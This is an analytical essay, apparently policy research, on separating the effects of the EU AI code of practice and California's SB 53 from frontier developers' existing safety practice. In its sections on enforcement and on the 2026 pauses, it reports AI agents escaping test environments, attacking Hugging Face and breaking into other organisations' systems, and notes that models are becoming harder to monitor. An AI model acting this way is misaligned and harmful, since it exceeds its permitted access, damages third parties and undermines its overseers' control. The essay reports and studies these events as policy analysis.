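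Many of the 21 signatories are not frontier developers, so the safety chapter is relevant to far fewer of them. The list doesn't include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company missing from the list may have refused to sign or may never have considered it.

The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. They could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Signing could also be useful outside Europe, since OpenAI asked California in 2025 to treat signatories as compliant with the state's rules. The American government, however, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some of these companies refused in order to show support for Washington. If so, a company's decision on whether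 to sign partly reflects politics and is a poor guide to its safety practice.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta, in a confidential paper on the second draft, called the text "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in Europe. Meta also argued publicly that the requirements went beyond the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist ruled out signing unless the text changed significantly, while Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February that it would not sign. In both accounts, Meta opposed the code well before the final text existed.

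Google and Microsoft had also complained that the code went beyond the Act, but both signed, so that objection alone cannot explain Meta's decision not to sign. Google and Microsoft may have thought the later drafts fixed the problem, or they may have valued the Commission's goodwill more than Meta did. Neither explanation implies that Meta's models were less safe. Meta later signed the White House accord in September 2026, so it did not object to all safety commitments.

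**xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter.** It said it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and show compliance by other means.

Its objection came after the chairs had already softened the copyright measures. The second draft would have required providers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others, but the third required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. This concession is another reason to be careful with compliance rates, since a provider can satisfy a duty to make reasonable efforts in many ways.

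xAI signed the code's safety chapter but not its copyright chapter. An evaluator could compare the company's conduct in the two areas while holding its managers and resources constant, but xAI chose which chapter to accept, so any difference might not be an effect of signing. If it signed the safety chapter because it already met most of its requirements, a better record on safety would reflect selection bias.

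### Why signatures mislead an evaluator

To see how drafting and signing interact, suppose the drafters have a list of ten safety practices, ordered from most to least common, and decide how far down the list the code goes. Provider A already follows the first eight, B the first seven, C the first six, D the first four and E the first two. Each will sign if it has to adopt no more than two new practices.

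| Practices in the code | Who signs | New practices adopted | Compliance among signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | A | 2 | 100% |
| First eight | A, B and C | 3 | 100% |
| First four | All five | 2 | 100% |

Drafters who want as many signatures as possible will choose the shortest of the three versions of the code. It has five times as many signatories as the longest but changes no more practices. An evaluator who counted signatures would rank it first, even though compliance is indistinguishable across the three.

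In the version with eight practices, the signatories follow all eight after signing, while D follows four and E follows two, an average of 37.5 per cent. The gap is 62.5 percentage points. As in the earlier example with five developers, most of that gap existed before anyone signed.

The AI Act also binds D and E, which the example has so far left out. If each adopts two more practices to satisfy the Act in its own way, their average rises to 62.5 per cent and the gap shrinks to 37.5 points, even though the signatories have changed nothing.

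The Act would have bound A, B and C even if nobody had written a code. If it would also have led them to adopt the same three practices, the code's own effect would be zero, while the Act and the code together would have changed three practices. An evaluator has to decide which effect to measure. Comparing signatories with refusers can at best show what signing adds to the Act, not what the Act achieved, because refusers must also comply with the Act to sell in the EU.

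The code can also directly affect providers that refuse to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati explain that these providers must show their own methods are as effective as the code's, which takes considerable effort. It may be easiest to copy much of the code without signing it. The AI Office also appears to use the code as a reference. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expects providers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm has represented providers in dealings with the AI Office.

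Signatories continue to discuss with the AI Office how the code applies, through a Signatory Taskforce that held its fourth meeting in July 2026. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office used the meeting to explain how data on a model's actual use can feed into risk assessment after release. The AI Office also restricted marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer accept a risk on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger from models already available. Providers may rely on these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence. Taskforce membership therefore gives companies a voice in interpreting the code, but in this case the AI Office took a strict position. Restricting the clauses could prevent backsliding, but a comparison of companies' conduct before and after signing would not show that effect.

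### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach during the first year as very cooperative. An evaluator should therefore separate the effect of the legal duty from the effect of possible penalties. The effect of penalties could begin to appear only after August 2026, except where providers made improvements in anticipation.

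OpenAI may be an example of such anticipation. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before the powers began, the company explained how its work on safety, security and transparency fitted the code. A good fit in July 2026 could mean that OpenAI had changed its practices to match the code or that the drafters had written the code around practices OpenAI already had. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when each practice began.

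The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data.

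Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, all of which had failed to publish a training-data summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the total for both sets of requests at more than 30. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included Chinese companies.

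If Mondaq's description is right, the AI Office chose which companies received copyright requests based on their apparent failures. A later study would probably find that these companies had worse records than companies that received no such request, but the requests would not be the cause. The safety requests went to developers of the most advanced models, so receiving one does not suggest poor conduct.

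The summer's incidents complicate any comparison of the periods before and after 2 August. In mid-July, an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. If either company has tightened its controls since then, it may have been reacting to the incidents, to the Commission's new powers or to pressure in the United States.

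Both companies had signed the full code, so signing did not prevent the incidents. This doesn't show that the code was ineffective, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Arab48 reports that Virkkunen maintains the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The third draft of the code reflected the same view and committed signatories to start assessing and reducing risks during development. If the Act does not cover testing, a provider could have complied with it fully and still caused all of that summer's damage.

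Every company replied to the August requests, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Commission followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

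According to ECO, Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Commission as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious problem for measuring compliance with the reporting duty, because the compliance rate is the number of incidents reported on time divided by the number that occurred, and nobody knows how many occurred. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents and may seem worse than one that doesn't look for them. Comparing the number of incidents at signatories and refusers has the same weakness.

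By November, enforcement had consisted mainly of requests for information and the replies to them. Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step, and a request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law. In their replies, providers will describe what they claim to do. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter from three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission is already preparing secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it tests models from signatories and refusers in the same way, evaluators will be able to compare the two groups without relying on what the companies chose to report.

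## What developers would have done without the rule

Even with independent tests, an evaluator has to estimate what a developer would have done without the rule, usually from the developer's past conduct. That works only if the developer would otherwise have kept its practices the same, and frontier developers seldom do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five dated February 2026 or later.

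A short equation shows how such movement distorts a before-and-after comparison. Just before a rule starts, a developer's conduct may already include some anticipatory compliance. Over the following year, its conduct might also have changed in a world where nobody expected a rule. Call that second quantity drift. Then

observed change = effect of the rule − anticipatory compliance + drift.

Drift is negative if the developer would have slipped back and positive if it would have tightened its practices voluntarily. Anticipatory compliance and averted backsliding therefore make the observed change smaller than the rule's effect, while voluntary tightening makes it larger. The earlier example with five developers used invented figures for these quantities. For real developers, the record gives some idea of the direction of these quantities but not their size.

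### Conduct that arrives before the rule

When an American state caps punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant, doctors there face less liability. In the best-known study of anticipation, *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, Malani and Reif (2015) found that the supply of doctors rose well before states adopted such caps. Researchers usually take this pattern to mean that the policy was endogenous, meaning that states adopted the caps because of the rise or for a related reason. But newspapers had discussed the reforms years ahead, so doctors could also have been acting on what they expected.

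Malani and Reif wrote the outcome at time t as

y(t) = λ₀d(t) + λ₁E[d(t+1)] + λ₂E[d(t+2)] + … + error.

Here d(t) is 1 if the policy is in force at time t and 0 if it isn't, and each E term is what people at time t expect about a later period. For a permanent policy that everyone foresees, the effect is λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + … after adoption and λ₂ + λ₃ + … two years before it. Unless those later terms are zero, the "before" period is already partly treated.

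A comparison that ignores anticipation understates a rule's effect if early and later responses are in the same direction. It leaves the early effect out of the total and measures the later effect from a baseline that the early effect has already raised. When Malani and Reif ignored anticipation, they estimated that the caps raised the supply of doctors by 1.1 per cent. When they allowed for it, they estimated an increase of between 1.5 and 2.6 per cent, with a further effect of 0.9 to 1.9 per cent in each of the two years before adoption.

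They did not claim to have a test that separates anticipation from endogeneity. Their larger estimates depend on an argument that the caps were not aimed at doctors and so were unlikely to be a response to the number of doctors. That argument fails for SB 53 because legislators aimed it at frontier developers and modelled it partly on what those developers did. If a safety framework appears before the law, developers may have written it in anticipation of the law, or legislators may have drawn the law's text from it.

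Expecting a rule can also make conduct worse before the rule takes effect. Malani and Reif cite a study of American landowners who killed endangered animals on their land because they expected a law against developing the animals' habitat. An AI developer might similarly rush to release a model before a documentation duty begins. Conduct would then be worse than usual just before the start date, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the improvement.

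An evaluator also has to decide when a rule begins to have effects. Economists usually state the "no-anticipation" assumption as the claim that a treatment has no effect before it starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation*, point out that this looks true by definition, since causes come before their effects. A developer that changes its conduct early is responding to news about the rule, which comes before the rule takes effect. For SB 53, an evaluator could measure effects from the bill's introduction, its signing in September 2025 or its effective date in January 2026, and each choice would measure the effect of a different event.

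A bill can affect conduct without becoming law. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol. If a developer improved its safety policy that summer because it expected the bill to pass, the improvement would now count as part of the baseline for judging SB 53.

### Framework dates and government deadlines

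The dates on which developers first published or substantially revised their frameworks show how hard anticipation is to detect.

| Date | Developer's document | Government action at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | White House commitments, two months earlier |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | EU negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act |
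| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework | Seoul summit, a few days later |
| October 2024 | Second version of Anthropic's policy | Veto of SB 1047, sixteen days earlier |
| February 2025 | First frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Deadline in the Seoul commitments |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's framework for SB 53 | Start of SB 53, thirteen days later |

Every document in the table was published close to the date of some government action. Governments have acted on AI so often since 2023 that a framework published in almost any month would have come out near one of those actions. A single case of close timing is therefore weak evidence that a rule prompted the document.

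The evidence from February 2025 is more persuasive because several companies acted at about the same time. The Seoul commitments asked signatories to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris that month. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sell different products and release models on different schedules, so they had no obvious commercial reason to publish their first frameworks within weeks of one another. The deadline almost certainly explains the timing, but we can't tell whether they would have published frameworks later without it, or whether those frameworks would have been better or worse.

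Other signatories seem to have let the deadline pass. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, counted eleven companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026. Including Anthropic, that makes twelve, so by their count at least four of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had no comparable framework. The pledge, which carried no penalties, appears to have led only some companies to act.

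The frameworks from February 2025 all existed before SB 53 or the EU code applied, so they count as baseline practice when evaluating either one. But an earlier government initiative determined at least their timing, and some of them might not exist if there had been no government pressure at all.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the strongest candidate for independent conduct, because no rule then required such a document. But when it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that such policies would become industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". It had also hoped that the policy would push its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of releasing models, and that competitors would copy it. It believes competitors did, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These other aims suggest that Anthropic would have written some policy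 with no law in prospect, but it still wrote the 2023 policy partly with future laws in mind.

The veto of SB 1047 comes closer to a natural test, because it removed the threat of a law. Sixteen days later, Anthropic issued the second version of its policy. According to Williams and Freund, this version widened a clause that let the company lower its safeguards. The original allowed that only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The new clause applied if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

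This is what one would expect if the policy had depended on the bill, but it is weak evidence of that. A revision of that size takes longer than sixteen days to write, and the AI Act had come into force two months before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept their frameworks after the veto. If fear of SB 1047 had been the main reason for having them, at least one company would probably have let its framework lapse.

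This test cannot be applied to the AI Act. Negotiators were already discussing duties for general-purpose models when Anthropic published its first policy, so developers have had reason to expect European rules for as long as they have had frameworks.

### Signs of a legal, commercial or safety motive

The date a company adopted a practice rarely shows on its own whether it acted from fear of law or from other motives, but the content of the practice can help. A company that acts because of a law will tend to use the law's categories and go no further than the law requires.

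This comparison is now possible at Anthropic, whose Frontier Compliance Framework exists to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. Two months later, the company removed radiological and nuclear risks from the voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a full category there. On those risks, the compliance framework now covers more than the voluntary policy does.

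That is some of the clearest evidence available that legal requirements affected what a framework contains, but it can be read in two ways. Anthropic may have thought these risks too unlikely to cause a catastrophe, as Williams and Freund suggest. In that case, without the law, no public document would have kept them. Or Anthropic may have dropped them from the voluntary policy because the compliance document already covered them, and would have kept them without that document.

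Commercial motives produce a different pattern, because companies publish what helps them sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on what they disclose. Twelve had published capability tests of their main model, but only four had tested its risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues explain that good capability results attract customers, whereas reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. We can expect companies to go on publishing capability results whatever the law requires, but we can be less sure that they will go on publishing risk results.

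The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the scored companies that belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. Such an incentive would sustain some disclosure without a law, but only about as much as a company's closest competitors provide.

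A safety motive is most credible when a company pays for something that customers can't easily see and no law yet requires. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Its policy tied these safeguards to a capability threshold, and the company applied them as a precaution because it was unsure whether its models had reached it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began three months later and may have played some part, but the models' capabilities explain the timing better.

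### Did disclosure slip without a law?

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it warned of "growing incentives to dial back" safety and disclosure programmes if the law failed. If that prediction is right, these programmes would have weakened without the law, and may already have declined somewhat in the years before it.

Before 2026, no American law required these disclosures, so the years from 2023 to 2025 show roughly what developers disclosed voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure this voluntary disclosure. In each edition, researchers score a company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it makes public, from a model's training data to the company's whistleblower policy, with one point for each indicator met.

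| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' search of public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for the other 6 |

Much of the fall from 58 to about 41 may come from changes to the index, so it may support Anthropic's prediction less strongly than it appears to. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were altered and 9 stayed the same. Wan and colleagues deliberately made some of them stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing a language model's ability as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

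The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below the average. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 was partly due to the method. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and companies used them to make information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The three averages therefore can't be read as a trend.

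Following the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. All six faced the harder questions, so those alone don't explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon, although a new mix of questions can hurt one company more than another. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025.

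Mistral's score also fell because Mistral, like Anthropic, supplied a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Declining to take part is a retreat from voluntary disclosure, but a smaller one than the 37-point fall suggests, because Mistral may still have followed some of the practices it stopped reporting.

The best evidence of backsliding comes from individual items that hardly depend on how the index is scored. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it didn't, although it was still one of the most open companies. Only about half of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each. That was fewer than in earlier editions, even though that part of the index was largely unchanged.

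Some disclosure increased. In the summer of 2023, the White House began asking developers to commit to protecting their models from theft. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 11 of the 16 companies that signed had published nothing about this protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some of them because the researchers had asked. The two counts cover different groups of companies, but the index, which has no legal force, clearly prompted some new disclosure.

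On balance, the record supports a modest version of Anthropic's argument. Several large developers became less open between 2024 and 2025, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. SB 53 would have prevented only part of this. The law requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lists what it must contain. Most of the items are basic, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply with the section without disclosing anything about training data, energy use or how many people use a model, which are among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

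SB 53 may do more than preserve existing practice on publishing risk assessments. In 2025, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the index's point for publishing risk tests at release. Google, Meta and xAI did not. The index covers more kinds of risk than SB 53 does, so a company that missed the point might have met a narrower test. Still, this requirement may well go beyond what some large developers already did. If more of them began publishing these assessments, that would be stronger evidence that the law had an effect than the publication of frameworks, however many there were.

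The index also offers rare evidence of selection bias. Companies that signed the EU code of practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't. Signing can't have caused most of that difference, because the scores cover models that were current in May 2025 and companies prepared their reports in May and June, before the final code existed. Companies kept correcting and adding to their disclosures until September, so a small part of the difference could have arisen later. Some signatories may also have been preparing for the code before it was final.

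### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can also weaken its promises. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. It also removed persuasion from the list of risks the framework tracks. Allowing itself to lower safeguards is not the same as lowering them, but the revision shows that one leading developer expected competition to strain its commitments.

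Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The February 2026 version removed that language.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had not led other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund report that the company's main justification was that less careful developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down and others did not.

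Anthropic warned that competition could lead developers to cut back, and five months later it had loosened one of its own commitments because of competition. Its own conduct is strong evidence that competition can weaken voluntary promises.

It is less clear how much Anthropic's conduct changed. Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it still promises to maintain its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. But it weakened its promises about future safeguards. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The old pledge was also less firm than many people believed, because the escape clause had always made it conditional. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause.

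The policy's disclosure requirements became stronger at the same time. Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund note that these reports seem broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU code already expect. Anthropic therefore expanded the commitments that overlapped with legal requirements and scaled back a promise that neither SB 53 nor the code required in that form. This pattern would result if laws protected only the commitments they codify. But one revision by one company can't establish that the law was the cause, especially as Anthropic had favoured disclosure long before it was compulsory.

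Anthropic dropped the pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, so a comparison of its commitments in December 2025 and March 2026 would show a decline under the law. Evaluators shouldn't conclude that the law caused the decline, because without the law Anthropic might still have dropped the pledge, and might have offered less disclosure in its place.

### What SB 53 lets a developer rewrite

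Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the company's internal use of its own models. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans, and the same is largely true of the final text.

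The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section does not require that the new version be as strict as the old one or that the state accept the justification.

Suppose a developer's framework promises an outside assessment of every new model. After a year, the developer finds the assessments slow and rewrites the promise to cover only models it considers unusually dangerous. It publishes the change and explains that outside assessors were scarce. Because it has complied with the law throughout, its compliance rate stays at 100 per cent, even though it now has fewer models assessed.

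The law is firmer about honesty. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It must also comply with its framework while the framework is in force, which gives its own commitments legal weight. To drop a commitment, it has to change the framework and disclose the change.

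SB 53 therefore constrains disclosure and truthfulness much more firmly than content. Consistent with this, Anthropic defended the law by saying only that developers could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned an early promise about its next level of safeguards just as it released a new model. Anthropic's page of past versions did not highlight the change, although a marked-up document linked from that page did discuss it. If a similar change to a compliance framework was material, SB 53 would require the developer to publish the new version conspicuously and state a justification.

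Publicity can indirectly affect what developers promise. A developer that has to explain a weaker promise to customers, journalists and its own staff may decide to keep the stronger one, much as Simmons argued that a public commitment gave governments more to lose by restricting payments. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after its February revision, which suggests that developers also have something to lose, but Anthropic made the change anyway.

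The amendment clause probably did not apply to that revision. Anthropic had designated its compliance framework as the document for complying with SB 53, and the pledge was in its voluntary policy. As the statute is worded, the duty to justify changes covers a developer's "frontier AI framework", so a company can rewrite a second, more ambitious document without triggering the duty. The ban on false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk is broader and could still apply to the voluntary document. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons anyway, so in explaining a major change, it behaved as an always-complier would.

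Developers may also keep two documents because of the law, since lawyers can move ambitious promises into the one that SB 53 doesn't enforce instead of deleting them. Anthropic said it separated the documents to set out best practices that go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. Both explanations could be true. An evaluator who read only the compliance framework would have missed the most important change to Anthropic's commitments in 2026. Reading only the voluntary policy would have led the evaluator to attribute it to SB 53, which doesn't govern it.

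### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the leading developers became more cautious than their published commitments seemed to require. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause after further incidents. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, wrote at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

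By November, OpenAI had made some of this caution routine. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needs more time to meet "our safety standards". OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live access to the internet, monitors them in most settings inside and outside the company, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

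No rule in force specifically required any of these pauses. SB 53's framework section does not require developers to stop training, and California's plan for emergency shutdown orders was still a proposal in November. The European Commission had gained the power on 2 August to restrict a model's access to the market, but its first formal step was to ask for information.

SB 53 and the EU code might still have required a pause indirectly. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so if a developer had committed in its framework to stop training when safeguards proved inadequate, stopping became a legal duty. Signatories of the EU code, including both companies, promise to decide whether to proceed with a model based on whether they judge its remaining risks acceptable. A legally required pause could therefore depend almost entirely on a standard the company chose for itself.

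Anthropic's case also shows that written commitments can be a poor predictor of conduct. In February, it gave up a promise that had implied it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Six months later, in August, it paused some of its riskier work. This pause was narrower than the one implied by the old pledge, which concerned the training and release of whole models. But an evaluator who took the February revision as a sign that Anthropic would no longer hold back would have been wrong.

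If developers would have tightened their controls after the incidents even without a law, drift for 2026 is positive. An evaluator who compares early 2026 with 2027 would then attribute improvements caused by the incidents to any law that took effect in between. An evaluation of New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, could make this error.

Drift can also reverse. A company that has just suffered a public failure has strong reasons to accept a 20 per cent computing overhead for monitoring. Those reasons may weaken after two or three years if there has been no new incident and a competitor is spending the same computing power on better models. Because the developer would at first have monitored its models anyway, a 2027 law requiring monitoring could show no effect in its first year and a large effect in its third.

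The timing of the pauses suggests that the incidents caused them, since the pauses came within weeks of the failures and did not follow the legal calendar. But the incidents also made strict legislation more likely, and developers knew it. By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules. If OpenAI paused partly to show legislators that it could control its own models, some of the apparent drift was anticipatory compliance, which has the opposite sign in the equation. The two can't be separated by date, because the same event in July gave the company both reasons to act.

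## How to separate a rule's effect from existing practice

Dates alone rarely show why a developer changed its conduct. An evaluator can learn more by comparing requirements, companies and drafts of the same rule. Each comparison depends on an assumption that may be false, so it helps to use several comparisons that would fail for different reasons.

### Which requirements asked for something new

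An overall compliance rate mixes easy duties with hard ones. To separate them, an evaluator splits the rule into items a reader could check, collects dated evidence of what every covered developer did before anyone expected the rule, and counts how many already met each item. If they all did, later compliance with that item can't show that any of them adopted a new practice. The evaluator can then look for adoption among the demanding requirements.

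SB 53's best-known duty, publishing a safety framework, does badly on this test. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, that the major developers had already "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve companies with published frameworks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. A framework from any of these companies in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that the law had an effect.

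Publishing the results of risk assessments seems to be a more demanding duty than the framework requirement, given how few companies in the 2025 transparency index did so at release. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes a Georgetown University researcher as saying that the covered companies were "basically already doing these things". That is a fair description of the frameworks, but it is less convincing for the publication of results.

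Some duties look demanding only because the law created someone to report to. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set themselves, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risk from using AI models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers had little reason to send that office such assessments before, so the baseline rate of reporting is almost necessarily close to zero. Checking whether a developer already made these assessments, and who saw them, is more informative about the law's effect.

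The level of detail at which existing practice is measured also matters. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies had a framework, but seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. These figures give an approximate baseline for the EU code's commitment on dividing responsibility for risk, though xAI's framework came out a month after the code.

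No company scored above 34 per cent overall, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Drafters could therefore write a rule made up entirely of existing practices that would still require a lot of every developer.

This method assumes that developers would otherwise have stayed at their baseline. An evaluator using it can miss cases where the rule kept developers from getting worse, and so should keep checking whether companies outside the rule are dropping the easy requirements. The evaluator can also mistake a temporary lapse for normal practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. A baseline based on that release would make the next one look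 like an improvement even without a law. Scoring several earlier releases reduces this risk.

### Comparing backers with other covered developers

A company that shaped or supported a rule is more likely to have met it beforehand. If the rule works, it should therefore change the conduct of the other covered developers more. To test this, an evaluator records each company's position before the vote, measures its conduct on the demanding requirements before and after the rule, and subtracts the backers' improvement from that of the other developers.

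Suppose a law has ten demanding requirements. The developers that backed it met seven on average before the law and eight afterwards, while the other covered developers went from three to seven. If the backers' gain of one shows how much every developer would have improved without the law, the law accounts for three of the four requirements the others gained.

That conclusion assumes that the law had no effect on its backers and that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Anthropic's argument for SB 53 contradicts the first assumption, because it implies that even responsible developers might have cut back without the law. If so, the figure of three is too low. The figure could also be too high, because developers that started far behind can copy practices others have published, while leading developers have little room to improve.

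Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts Anthropic, which already published detailed safety documents, with xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque testing. If xAI starts publishing risk assessments with every new model and Anthropic carries on as before, that would be consistent with SB 53 having an effect. But xAI had also promised to share test results and signed the safety chapter of the EU code, so those commitments could also explain the change.

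A cleaner comparison would need a covered developer that had no influence on the rules, and there may not be one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that largely the same companies gave regulators their views on all of them, and named Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator can still compare how strongly each company supported a particular clause, since a company may ask for one duty and oppose another in the same bill.

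### Provisions that legislators struck out

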